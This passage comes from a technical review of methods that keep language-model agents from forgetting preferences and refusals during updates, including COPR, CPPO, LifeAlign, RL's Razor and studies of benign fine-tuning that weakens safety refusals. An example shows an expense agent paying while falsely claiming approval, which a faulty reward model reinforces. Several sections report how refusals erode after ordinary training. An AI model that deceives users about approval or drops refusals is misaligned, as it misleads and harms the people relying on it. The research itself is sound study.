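2. Compute a target distribution. Multiply the previous policy's probability for each ranked answer by exp(reward/β), then rescale so that the answers in the list sum to one. Because the list is short, this avoids the uncomputable constant Z(x).
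3. Train the policy so that its relative probabilities for these answers match the target.
4. For a stored sample of old prompts, keep the policy's distance from the old targets below a threshold.

Suppose labellers rank three runs of the expense agent. The best asks before paying, the next pays and then tells the user, and the worst pays silently. Their rewards are 2/3, 0 and −2/3. If the previous policy assigns all three equal probability and β is 1, the target probabilities are 56%, 29% and 15%. Once the policy reaches these targets, the fitting loss stops changing it, and if the policy overshoots, the loss moves it back towards them.

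The target covers only the listed answers, so training could match it while making all three less probable. COPR therefore adds a supervised loss on the best answer. The target also depends only on rank, so a narrow win and a clear one produce the same rewards.

The fourth step uses a multiplier λ for each old task. After every training step, COPR updates it by

ln λ ← ln λ + α · λ · ( distance from the old target − threshold )

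where α is a learning rate. If the policy has drifted too far, the bracket is positive and λ grows, which gives the old task more weight in the loss. When the policy comes back within the limit, λ shrinks and leaves more room for the new task. With λ at 1, α at 0.1 and an excess distance of 0.5, one step raises λ by about 5%.

The threshold is set to the distance at the start of each round, so losses can build up. If a round ends with the policy further from an old target than it began, that larger distance becomes the limit for the next round. A developer who wants lasting protection for payment pages could keep the original threshold.

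*COPR* tests the method with Llama-7B on three tasks in turn: answering questions, summarising posts and continuing film reviews in a positive tone. Each replay method kept 5% of the earlier data. Automatic scorers rated the answers from 0 to 1.

| Method | Questions | Summaries | Reviews | Average | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training with EWC | 0.792 | 0.771 | 0.645 | 0.736 | −0.013 |
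| DPO with replay | 0.828 | 0.775 | 0.672 | 0.758 | −0.024 |
| COPR | 0.860 | 0.783 | 0.679 | 0.774 | −0.029 |
| RLHF retrained on all data | 0.867 | 0.799 | 0.692 | 0.786 | – |

COPR had the best average of the sequential methods but forgot slightly more than DPO with replay. It still finished higher because it had learned more in the first place. The table implies that COPR's average score on the first two tasks fell from about 0.851 just after the model learned them to 0.822 at the end, while the average for DPO with replay fell from about 0.826 to 0.802. EWC forgot least and finished lowest, but it learned only from the best answers here, so its result is weak evidence of how EWC would perform when trained on comparisons.

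Retraining on all data averaged 0.786, which is 0.012 higher than COPR's average. The size of this gap is uncertain because the retrained model's scores had reported spreads of 0.04 to 0.07 on the individual tasks.

Most of COPR's lead over DPO with replay seems to come from the adjustable multiplier. With the multiplier fixed at 1, the average was 0.761, close to the 0.758 of DPO with replay. This makes sense because subtracting a constant threshold doesn't change the gradient, so a fixed multiplier turns the constraint into ordinary replay of the old targets. Removing the old-task constraints lowered the average to 0.700.

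COPR needed surprisingly little old data. Its average was 0.764 with 1% replay, 0.778 with 2%, 0.774 with 5% and 0.784 with 10%. The dip between 2% and 5% suggests that differences of about 0.005 are noise. Forgetting depended more on the amount of replay, with backward transfer improving from −0.041 at 1% to −0.019 at 10%. The average also varied from 0.762 to 0.784 with the order of the tasks, a wider range than COPR's lead of 0.016 over DPO with replay.

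People also preferred COPR's answers to those from DPO with replay, but they were revising GPT-4's verdicts, so their judgements were not independent of GPT-4.

Unlike the preprint, the version of *COPR* published in 2025 draws the size of the reward range at random and minimizes squared differences between log-probabilities instead of a KL divergence. The squared differences give every ranked answer equal weight, including a good answer that the current model would rarely produce. The scores above are for the preprint's version.

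### CPPO: deciding what to learn from and what to retain

Replay and COPR both need old examples, but CPPO, from Zhang and Lei's team, assumes that these are no longer available. It modifies PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm in standard RLHF, by giving each of the model's answers two weights. One controls how strongly the model learns from the answer's reward. The other controls the strength of a retention penalty, which is the squared difference between the answer's log-probability under the new policy and under the policy from the previous task.

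The weights depend on how probable the answer is and how well the reward model scores it, compared with the rest of the batch.

| Probability of the answer | Reward | Weight on learning | Weight on retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Higher | Higher |
| High | Low | Higher | Lower |
| Low | High | Higher | Lower |
| Low | Low | Lower | Lower |
| Other cases | | Normal | Normal |

A value counts as "high" or "low" if it is more than a chosen number of standard deviations above or below the batch average. Suppose the expense agent usually attaches the correct receipt and earns a high reward for it. CPPO reinforces this habit and holds its probability steady. If the agent usually picks the wrong cost category and earns a low reward, CPPO weakens the retention penalty so that learning can change the habit. An unlikely run with a low reward gets little weight for either learning or retention,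 since it may be noise. A simple linear rule can set the weights, or a small optimisation can recompute them for each batch.

This is a sensible way to avoid preserving bad habits, but it depends on the current reward model to identify good ones. The retention penalty also acts on answers to the current prompts, so it has the same limitation as the KL penalty that Luo and colleagues set out to replace.

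Zhang and colleagues tested CPPO on the two groups of Reddit posts described above, with a small GPT-2 model as the policy. They report that it beat both retraining with PPO and several continual learning methods. This was an easy test because both stages involved summarising posts and only the topics changed. LifeAlign reports that its own version of CPPO did much worse on six more varied tasks.

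### LifeAlign: a focused loss and filtered updates

LifeAlign combines replay with a modified DPO loss and then edits the weight update before keeping it. Li and colleagues call the loss focalized preference optimization:

−( 1 − σ(β·m) )² · log σ(β·m)

The factor in front of the logarithm shrinks as the model becomes confident about a pair. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that it hasn't learned and leaves well-learned old pairs largely alone. Li and colleagues describe the loss as nearly identical to DPO's for new or poorly learned pairs. One can check this by dividing its gradient by DPO's, which gives

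(1 − s)² − 2s(1 − s) · log s, with s = σ(β·m)

| Implicit reward gap β·m | DPO gradient | Focal gradient | Focal relative to DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (wrong order) | 0.88 | 1.08 | 1.2 |
| 0 (no preference yet) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.6 |
| 2 (clearly learned) | 0.12 | 0.005 | 0.04 |

The claim is only roughly right. When the model has not moved from its reference on a pair, as with a new pair, the gap is zero and the focal loss gives 60% of DPO's gradient. The focal loss does shift the relative emphasis as intended, weighting a new pair about 60 times as heavily as a pair with a gap of 2, compared with about 4 times under DPO.

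This depends on keeping the reference fixed. Li and colleagues define the gap relative to the unadapted model, so old pairs start a new round with the gaps they gained in earlier rounds. If the latest model were the reference, the loss would treat old and new pairs the same at the start of a round.

LifeAlign adds a random 20% of each task's comparisons to a fixed-size replay buffer and mixes the buffer with the next task's data. After training, it processes the resulting update to the LoRA adapter in three steps.

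First, LifeAlign uses singular value decomposition to remove what it treats as noise. The decomposition splits a matrix into a sum of simple patterns, each with a number for its strength. LifeAlign keeps the strongest patterns until they account for 90% of the total squared strength. If the strengths are 3, 1 and 0.5, the squares are 9, 1 and 0.25. The first pattern accounts for 88% of the total and the first two for 98%, so LifeAlign keeps two and drops the third. This step might also remove a rare but important behaviour if its pattern is weak.

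Second, LifeAlign treats each update as one long vector and splits the cleaned update into a part in the space spanned by the updates from all earlier tasks and a part at right angles to that space. It halves the first part and keeps the second unchanged. If the only earlier update pointed along (1, 0), a new update of (−0.6, 0.8) would become (−0.3, 0.8). Third, LifeAlign adds the result to the adapter and saves it for comparison with later updates.

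The shared part can reinforce earlier learning, although Li and colleagues describe it as the part that conflicts. An update of (0.6, 0.8) points partly the same way as the old one, but LifeAlign still cuts it to (0.3, 0.8). GEM would change only the opposing update. The damping can also hinder wanted changes such as the 50-euro limit, because the update that weakens an old habit may well lie along the old directions.

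Li and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on their sequence of six tasks. The table averages three scores out of 100. Two of them, BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L, measure word overlap with a reference answer, and the third comes from an AI judge.

| Method | Backward transfer | Final average |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | −13.36 | 22.34 |
| GEM | −11.90 | 25.93 |
| O-LoRA (new adapters at right angles to old ones) | −10.46 | 23.50 |
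| EWC | −8.75 | 26.09 |
| CPPO | −8.40 | 25.89 |
| Replay | −4.46 | 32.22 |
| L2P (learned prompts instead of new weights) | +1.85 | 18.81 |
| LifeAlign | +0.91 | 37.67 |
| Joint training on all tasks | – | 38.00 |

L2P had the best backward transfer but the worst final average, because it learned the tasks poorly. Among the older methods, plain replay was clearly the strongest. LifeAlign nearly matched joint training and passed it on the judge's score, 57.42 to 57.01. Joint training is therefore a strong baseline but not an upper bound, since tasks can also interfere with one another when a model learns them together.

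Editing the update raised the final judge score more than the focal loss did. With neither, the score was 49.11, the same as for plain replay. It rose to 51.83 with the focal loss alone, 55.63 with editing alone, and 57.42 with both.

LifeAlign's advantage over replay depended heavily on the model. Its final judge score was 57.42 against replay's 49.11 on Qwen and 60.84 against 57.31 on Llama-3.1-8B, but only 60.08 against 59.42 on Mistral-7B. The gain on Mistral is hardly large enough to justify the extra work. LifeAlign did hold up better when the order of the six tasks was reversed on Qwen, where its backward transfer on the judge's score was +0.51, compared with −3.41 for replay and −5.64 for CPPO. Li and colleagues did not test COPR, so no direct comparison with LifeAlign is available.

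### Bringing in objectives one at a time

A developer who can still score every objective must also choose when to add each one to training. Sequential preference optimization (SPO; Lou and colleagues, 2025) trains on one kind of preference at a time and uses each stage's model as the reference for the next. *STAGE* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps every earlier objective in the reward when it adds a new one.

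STAGE first runs a 50-step trial on all objectives to find which improve slowly or erratically. It then trains with PPO, starting with the hardest. For each active objective, it tracks how far the current average reward is below the best average in that stage. When this shortfall is small for every active objective, both at the latest step and summed over a recent window, STAGE adds the next objective. If that doesn't happen within 100 steps, it adds the next objective anyway. When computing an answer's reward, STAGE gives more weight to the objectives on which that answer scores low, so that easy objectives don't dominate.

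With 15 objectives, STAGE averaged 44.8 over 16 benchmarks on Qwen3-0.6B, compared with 39.3 for ordinary PPO on all objectives at once. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, the averages were 62.9 and 57.6. Most of this lead comes from two tests based on OR-Bench, a benchmark for needless refusals. The two methods differ little on the other 14 tests, where STAGE averaged 40.3 and ordinary PPO 40.7 on the smaller model, and 60.6 and 59.4 on the larger one.

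The same experiment is weak evidence about SPO as Lou and colleagues designed it. An adapted version of SPO, trained sequentially, scored 6.6 on the small model, far below the untrained base model's 32.8. But it also scored about 4% on a spam test and 5% on a toxicity test, where the base model scored about 50%. A model that had only lost a preference should still do about as well as guessing, so these scores suggest that it had stopped giving usable answers. Tong and colleagues also split the data by source as a stand-in for separate preferences.

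Tong and colleagues did not measure forgetting for each objective, and each result comes from a single run. STAGE also assumes that the developer knows all the objectives at the start. Its main idea could still help with later updates. If the expense agent's old recordings are gone but the reward model for asking before payment remains, the developer can keep that reward active while training on the new program. This would work only to the extent that the old reward model scores the new screens correctly.

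### Choosing a method by what data may be kept

The table lists a reasonable starting point for each situation. No experiment has compared all of these options on the same model and tasks.

| What the developer may keep | Where to start | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| All old comparisons | Remove outdated labels, then retrain on everything | Rising cost, and interference between tasks |
| A small sample of comparisons | Replay with a fixed share for each important behaviour; try COPR or LifeAlign if old preferences still weaken | Too few examples of rare cases |
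| Old prompts but no answers or labels | Penalise changes from the old model's outputs on those prompts | Preserves the old model's mistakes |
| The old model and statistics computed before deletion | EWC or a similar weight penalty | Underestimates the importance of strongly held preferences |
| The old policy and reward models only | Keep the old reward active, or use CPPO | The reward model may misjudge new screens |

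Where replay is possible, it makes sense to try it first, because it is simple and beat several more elaborate methods in Li and colleagues' tests. For the expense agent, the developer could build most of the replay set from recordings made in a test copy of the software, with invented invoices and suppliers. Using a few hundred of these recordings with fresh labels would avoid the privacy problem and reflect the current spending rule.

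If the developer cannot keep any of the old recordings, it must compute the statistics for EWC before the deletion date. In practice, this means computing them at the end of every round, even if the next update seems unlikely to need them.

The evidence behind these recommendations comes from short sequences of text tasks, with two tasks for CPPO, three for COPR and six for LifeAlign. In each experiment, the method had access to the boundaries between tasks. When an agent is in use, however, feedback on different tasks arrives mixed together, and a developer may not notice for weeks that users' preferences have changed. Automatic scorers produced nearly all the results.

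The teams also ran and tuned the rival methods themselves. Li and colleagues tested a range of values for LifeAlign's damping and noise thresholds and used the best ones in their main experiments. CPPO performed best in the paper that introduced it but worse than plain replay in Li and colleagues' paper, possibly because of the harder tasks, the different implementation, or both.

None of the continual learning benchmarks tests whether a method can drop a preference people no longer hold. Zhang and colleagues motivate CPPO by citing how public views changed during the COVID-19 pandemic, but their two tasks differ only in topic.

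## Training on the model's own outputs to limit forgetting

Replay, weight penalties and projected updates limit forgetting without changing the new training data. A developer can also change where the new data come from. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 found that models forget less when they train on outputs they have just produced. Most of these experiments used tasks with checkable answers, so they are weaker evidence about preference learning.

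### Three sources of training data

Supervised fine-tuning uses fixed example answers, such as recordings of an accountant filing expense claims, and DPO usually uses fixed comparison pairs. Researchers call both offline training because the developer collects the data before training starts.

In on-policy training, the current model keeps producing new outputs, and a person, a program or a reward model scores them. The reinforcement learning stage of RLHF works this way. DPO can also be close to on-policy if the model regularly generates new pairs of outputs and someone labels them.

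The difference grows during training. After a few hundred steps, the expense agent may no longer make the mistakes in its recorded pairs, and it may make new ones that aren't in the recordings. Offline training keeps correcting the old mistakes and gives the agent no feedback on the new ones.

### Less forgetting for the same new skill

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same prompts. Reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a text model, to solve mathematics problems, answer chemistry questions and choose the right software tool, and OpenVLA, a robot model with 7 billion parameters, to pick up a can in simulation. To measure forgetting, they tested the text models on six public benchmarks of abilities they had before this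 training, such as general knowledge and coding, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

A method that learns less usually forgets less, so the team trained dozens of models with different settings, such as learning rates and batch sizes, and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. At equal performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the old abilities than supervised fine-tuning. As the new skill improved, scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning. The gap was widest in mathematics. Increasing model size did not remove the trade-off, which appeared in supervised fine-tuning on chemistry at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

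The team then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under any training method. The best predictor was the KL divergence between the starting model π₀ and the trained model π on prompts from the new task. A developer can measure it without data from earlier tasks. This divergence averages log(π₀/π) over the starting model's outputs, while the RLHF penalty averages log(π/π₀) over the trained model's outputs.

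Most of the evidence that KL divergence predicts forgetting comes from a small network that classified handwritten digits as even or odd. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so there were many correct solutions. Forgetting was defined as the loss of accuracy on pictures of clothing. Each method had about 500 runs, counting checkpoints saved partway through training. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the Fisher-weighted change in the weights, which EWC penalises, explained only 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

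To test whether moving away from the starting model causes forgetting, which a correlation alone can't show, the team also changed the distance directly. For the digit task, they calculated the correct labels that would move the network least and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The network then forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore preserve old abilities if its examples are close enough to what the model already does.

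### Why the model's own outputs keep it near its start

Suppose the expense agent can attach a receipt by dragging the file or using a menu, and the company accepts both. At first the agent drags the file correctly 40% of the time, uses the menu correctly 10% of the time and attaches the wrong file 50% of the time.

In 100 attempts during on-policy training, the agent succeeds about 40 times by dragging and 10 times by using the menu. If training reinforces these successes equally, the agent moves towards dragging 80% of the time and using the menu 20% of the time, which preserves the original 4-to-1 ratio. If the developer instead trains the agent on recordings of an accountant who always uses the menu, the agent has to abandon dragging, its more common correct method.

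| Final behaviour | Drag | Menu | Wrong file | KL(π ‖ π₀) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0 |
| Own successes, reinforced equally | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.69 |
| Always drag | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.92 |
| Imitate the accountant | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2.30 |

All three trained agents succeed every time, but the last one has moved more than three times as far from its start as the first. The smallest possible distance for a perfect agent is −log(0.5) = 0.69, where 0.5 is the starting chance of success. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal prove that reinforcement learning with a success-or-failure reward reaches this nearest solution under idealised conditions, which neural networks don't generally meet. Ordinary gradient steps may make the agent use the more common method more than 80% of the time, but even an agent that always drags the file stays much closer to its start than one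 that imitates the accountant.

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning also penalises wrong answers, so the team tested whether this explained the result by training on the chemistry task with four methods. An on-policy method that learned only from correct answers caused roughly as little forgetting as one that also learned from wrong ones. SimPO, a relative of DPO that learns from fixed pairs, caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning.

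The SimPO result is the closest this study comes to offline preference training, but it doesn't show how DPO would behave. SimPO has no reference model to limit how far the trained model drifts, and other models had written both the correct and the incorrect answers. Pairs sampled from the agent itself might have caused less forgetting.

### Independent tests and rival explanations

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives results for the two larger models. Gain is the improvement on the new task in percentage points, and drop is the average loss on the other tasks. The supervised examples came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and compares their rewards.

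| Model and new task | Supervised gain | Supervised drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
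| Qwen 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

GRPO learned less than supervised fine-tuning on instruction following, which may be partly why it forgot less. On the arithmetic puzzles, however, it learned far more and had no measurable forgetting.

The models still forgot severely when the team sampled answers once from the starting model, kept the correct ones and trained on them for two passes. After training on instruction following, the smaller Llama model's KL divergence was 52.4 with this method and 2.6 with GRPO. The agent's own successes define the nearest solution in the receipt example, but a model that trains repeatedly on a few fixed answers can memorise them and overshoot that solution. Forgetting was mild or absent when the team collected new answers at the start of each pass. A developer may therefore get most of the benefit from a few rounds of fresh outputs,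 without sampling at every step.

Chen, Razin and colleagues found only a moderate correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting. In one run, a small Qwen model reached a divergence of 3.0 and dropped 14 points on other tasks. In another, a small Llama model trained on a different task reached a divergence of 70.6 with no drop. KL divergence may help compare two ways of training the same model on the same task, but no single value is safe for every update.

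They explain the advantage of on-policy training differently, in terms of separate clusters of behaviour. In their simulation, on-policy training moved one cluster towards the new task and left the cluster for old knowledge mostly in place. Supervised training took probability from the old cluster to cover the new task. When the new task was very different from anything the simulated model already did, on-policy training caused forgetting too.

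For multimodal models, the main evidence comes from *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (Lai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). They trained the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on seven sets of questions about images, one after another. Final accuracy averaged 54.0% with supervised fine-tuning and 60.0% with GRPO, which was on average 10.4 and 2.3 points below each task's best, respectively. In a smaller test on three tasks, forgetting was also lower with GRPO (0.4 points) than with supervised fine-tuning and 25% replay (2.8 points).

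GRPO sometimes learned less of the new task, which may partly explain why it forgot less. On questions about medical images, it raised accuracy only from 21.8% to 41.3%, while supervised fine-tuning reached 62.2%. The supervised runs also used a learning rate ten times as high, which could have increased their forgetting. *RL's Razor* searched a wider range of settings, so learning rates are unlikely to explain the whole difference in forgetting.

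Lai and colleagues attribute GRPO's stability to selective updates. If all eight sampled answers to a question are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the group average, so GRPO learns nothing from that question. Supervised fine-tuning pushes the model towards the given answer every time. This can't be the full explanation, because simpler on-policy methods that still update when every answer is right also caused little forgetting in the other two studies.

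*Retaining by Doing* and Lai and colleagues' study both suggest that the KL penalty was not the main reason for the reduced forgetting. Models trained with GRPO usually kept their old abilities about as well without the penalty as with it, although Lai and colleagues had to restart some unstable runs. However, Luo and colleagues' results on image reasoning show that on-policy training does not always protect old abilities.

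### Learning from demonstrations through self-distillation

On-policy training normally needs a score for each output. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, replace the score with a demonstration. Their method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), uses the same model as both teacher and student:

1. The student receives a prompt and writes its own answer.
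2. The teacher receives the same prompt with an expert's example answer, and calculates how probable each possible next token would be at every point in the student's answer.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The student thus learns from how the example changes the model's behaviour, without copying the example word for word. On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose the right tool 42% of the time without an example and 100% of the time with a relevant one. The second figure is less impressive because the example contained a correct answer, but the 50 reasoning traces the team checked by hand were also valid. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by supervised fine-tuning. When the team trained one model on three skills in turn, it kept the earlier skills with SDFT but lost much of them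 with supervised fine-tuning.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), which studies a related method, reports that training on the teacher's outputs worked substantially worse than training on the student's own outputs.

SDFT could be useful when labels are scarce, because one demonstration can guide many new outputs without further judgements. A developer could show the expense agent a run in which it asks before paying, then train it to behave that way without the example. But the teacher can generalise wrongly from a demonstration. If the example shows the agent making a permitted 12-euro purchase without asking, the teacher might stop asking about larger payments too. *iSDFT* (2026) points out that SDFT treats the teacher as the complete target at each step, which favours learning over stability, and proposes limiting the teacher's influence.

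### Offline pairs as preparation

A model can't learn from its own successes if it never succeeds. One solution is to train it offline first, then switch to on-policy training. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters did this to prepare a 397-billion-parameter open-weight Qwen model for legal, tax and journalistic research. The company used two rounds of DPO, with an added supervised loss on the preferred answers, as a "warm start" for reinforcement learning.

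Because the pairs were collected offline, the team could use a judge that would have been too expensive to call throughout reinforcement learning. For research tasks, they cut off a recorded run at an important decision and had several models continue from there, so each comparison concerned a single decision. The expense agent's developer could do the same by saving the state of a test copy at a payment page and comparing only what the agent does next.

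The first DPO round improved several abilities, but coding scores fell by 2.9% and writing scores by 3.3% in relative terms. To limit such losses in the second round, the team constrained the model more tightly to the reference model, lowered the learning rate and made only one pass through the data. On tasks held out from DPO, they sampled several answers per prompt and recorded the best reward. DPO raised the best reward however many answers they sampled, which suggests that the model could still produce good answers for reinforcement learning to make more likely.

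This is a developer's observation about its own pipeline. The comparison before and after DPO doesn't show whether supervised fine-tuning alone would have prepared the model equally well, or how much each part of the warm start contributed.

### When the reward comes from comparisons

A program can check an arithmetic answer or a tool call, but a reward model fitted to a few hundred comparisons will make mistakes. On-policy training can then reinforce outputs that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Suppose the expense agent asks before paying 90% of the time, pays silently 8% of the time, and pays while falsely claiming approval 2% of the time. The reward model gives 1 point for asking, 0 for paying silently and, wrongly, 2 for the false claim. With β at 1, the ideal policy from RLHF makes the false claim 5.5% of the time. With β at 0.25, it does so 55% of the time, and without a KL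 penalty it always does.

Small errors in a learned reward can also remove the preference for nearby solutions. In the receipt example, dragging the file and using the menu had the same reward. If a learned reward gives them 1.00 and 1.05, the highest-scoring policy without a KL penalty always uses the menu, even though the difference is noise. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the agent still drags the file about 71% of the time. The KL penalty may therefore matter much more for learned rewards than it did in experiments with checkable answers, although it did not fully prevent the losses in InstructGPT and ChatGLM.

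An agent's behavior can change greatly in rare situations even when the average KL divergence on new-task prompts is small. Suppose one in 1,000 of these prompts shows a supplier payment, and training reduces the agent's chance of asking on that prompt from 99% to 1%. The KL divergence on that prompt is about 4.5, but it adds only 0.0045 to the average. The developer still needs to test the old payment pages directly.

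### Choosing an approach with few labels

Training on the agent's new outputs may require new labels. Over four training passes with 600 comparisons each, people label 600 pairs if the pairs stay fixed, but 2,400 if the agent writes new ones for each pass. A reward model can score the new outputs instead, at the risk of errors like those above. Labels on new outputs can also be more useful, as in Asghari and colleagues' experiments, so on-policy training won't always need more labels in total.

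For the expense agent, the developer can start by automatically checking as much of the task as possible. In a test copy of the software, a program can check whether the agent attached the right receipt and asked the user before pressing a payment button. The program should read the software's log rather than rely on the agent's report of what it did. On-policy training can then use these checks without human labels, provided the training tasks include supplier payments.

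For preferences that a program can't check, it is reasonable to spread the labels over a few rounds. With 600 labels, people could compare 150 pairs of outputs from the current agent in each of three rounds, leaving 150 labels for checking its behaviour on old and new tasks. After each round, the developer would run DPO on the new pairs, mixed with replay where possible. This schedule is based on the finding that a few rounds of fresh outputs can be enough, and it avoids relying on a reward model trained on very little data. However, the experiments on fresh outputs used checkable answers, so it is uncertain how much the schedule would reduce forgetting of preferences.

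## Keeping refusals and safety limits when the model is trained on new tasks

Many updates use no preference data. For example, the developer of the expense agent may record an accountant filing claims and train the agent to imitate the recordings. After such training, a model may carry out harmful requests that it used to refuse, even though the recordings have nothing to do with such requests.

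### From the 2023 finding to newer models

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data could make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. Researchers usually measure this with the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful response. Despite the word "attack", many of these tests use direct requests that don't try to trick the model.

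The problem persists in newer models, but its size depends on how the developer trains them. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ordinary, harmless instructions. The table compares training all the weights with training a LoRA adapter. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Training | Attack success | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
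| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 65.3% |

The runs that trained all the weights damaged the model's general abilities. A score of 28% on MMLU is close to the 25% expected from guessing, and few developers would release such a model. The LoRA run in the last row is more worrying, because the model kept nearly all its knowledge while its attack success rate rose sevenfold. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same LoRA training raised the rate only from 7.3% to 9.1%.

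Commercial models can also refuse harmful tasks less often after training on harmless ones. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained two commercial models on harmless coding tasks. Gemini-2.0-flash refused 19.9% of harmful coding tasks before the training and 3.2% afterwards, while GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate fell from 40.1% to 37.0%. Both models are more than a year and a half old, so the results don't show how much the refusal rate of a leading 2026 model would fall.

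### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

Training on new tasks may weaken refusals because safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Forcing the base model, which had no safety training, to begin its answers with an apology and a refusal reduced its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%. The KL divergence between the two models was also concentrated in the first few tokens. If refusals depend on so few tokens, a new task that teaches the model to start every answer differently can remove them.

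Hahm and colleagues observed such a shift after training an agent on harmless web tasks. The first tokens of its responses to harmful requests moved towards compliance. Qi and colleagues propose penalising large changes to the first tokens during fine-tuning. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) instead constrains "safety tokens", which it finds by comparing the probabilities that an aligned model and its base version give to each token.

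Another explanation is that fine-tuning leaves the model's signal for refusing in place, but a stronger signal for complying overtakes it. Guo, Chen and colleagues found this when they decoded the intermediate layers of a fine-tuned Llama model. Ten safety examples were enough to bring the attack success rate back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. These results suggest that the model could still recognise harmful requests. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern in audio models.

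Guo, Chen and colleagues locate the cause in the last layers, partly because copying the aligned model's last-layer state into the fine-tuned model restored 97% of its preference for refusing. That test is weak evidence, since the last layer's state almost completely determines the next token even if the change began in an earlier layer. Their more useful finding is that careful data selection helped but did not solve the problem. Training on the 100 harmless examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety gave an attack success rate of 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that a method meant to preserve the internal structure behind refusals during training kept refusals much better than plain LoRA when models learned school mathematics.

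Training on the new data may also make the model more compliant. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that teaching a model to answer harmless requests it had previously refused can weaken its refusals of harmful ones, although ordinary harmless data did only modest damage in the experiments. Training agents on recordings of completed tasks may have a similar effect, because the agent carries out the task in every recording.

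An agent may complete more harmful tasks after training because it has become more capable, even if it is no more willing to do them. Hahm and colleagues trained three open models on web tasks, and all three then completed more harmful tasks. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's completion rate on these tasks rose from 23.8% to 61.9%, and its refusal rate fell from 31.8% to 7.9%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's completion rate rose from 14.3% to 57.1%, but its refusal rate also rose, from 3.2% to 12.7%. Before training, the Qwen agent rarely refused and probably failed at many harmful tasks because it couldn't operate the websites. Developers should therefore count refusals separately from completed tasks.

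### Treating safety as an earlier task

If the loss of refusals is a form of forgetting, methods from continual learning should reduce it. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Unforgotten Safety* for a service that trains customised models on data its customers upload. The provider controls the training but not the data, which may contain harmful examples.

The team first used 10,000 examples to teach the base model LLaMA2-7B to be safe. Half were harmful requests paired with refusals. The rest were harmless requests that the model should answer even though they resembled harmful ones. The team then trained LoRA adapters on three customer tasks: school mathematics (the GSM8K dataset), judging whether film reviews are positive (SST2) and writing Python code. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate after training on harmless data, followed by the score on the customer's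 task, both in percent.

| Method | How it protects refusals | Mathematics | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | No protection | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| DER | Replays harmful requests with the old model's output scores | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |
| Refresh Learning | Replays refusals, with a small unlearning step before each update | 0.2 / 22.0 | 0.2 / 87.3 | 0.0 / 20.1 |
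| A-GEM | Removes the part of each gradient that opposes stored refusals | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 20.7 |
| EWC | Penalises changes to important weights | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |
| LwF | Keeps the last hidden layer close to the old model's on the new data | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
| MagMax | Merges the two models, keeping the larger change to each weight | 16.0 / 22.8 | 2.2 / 90.4 | 9.3 / 14.6 |

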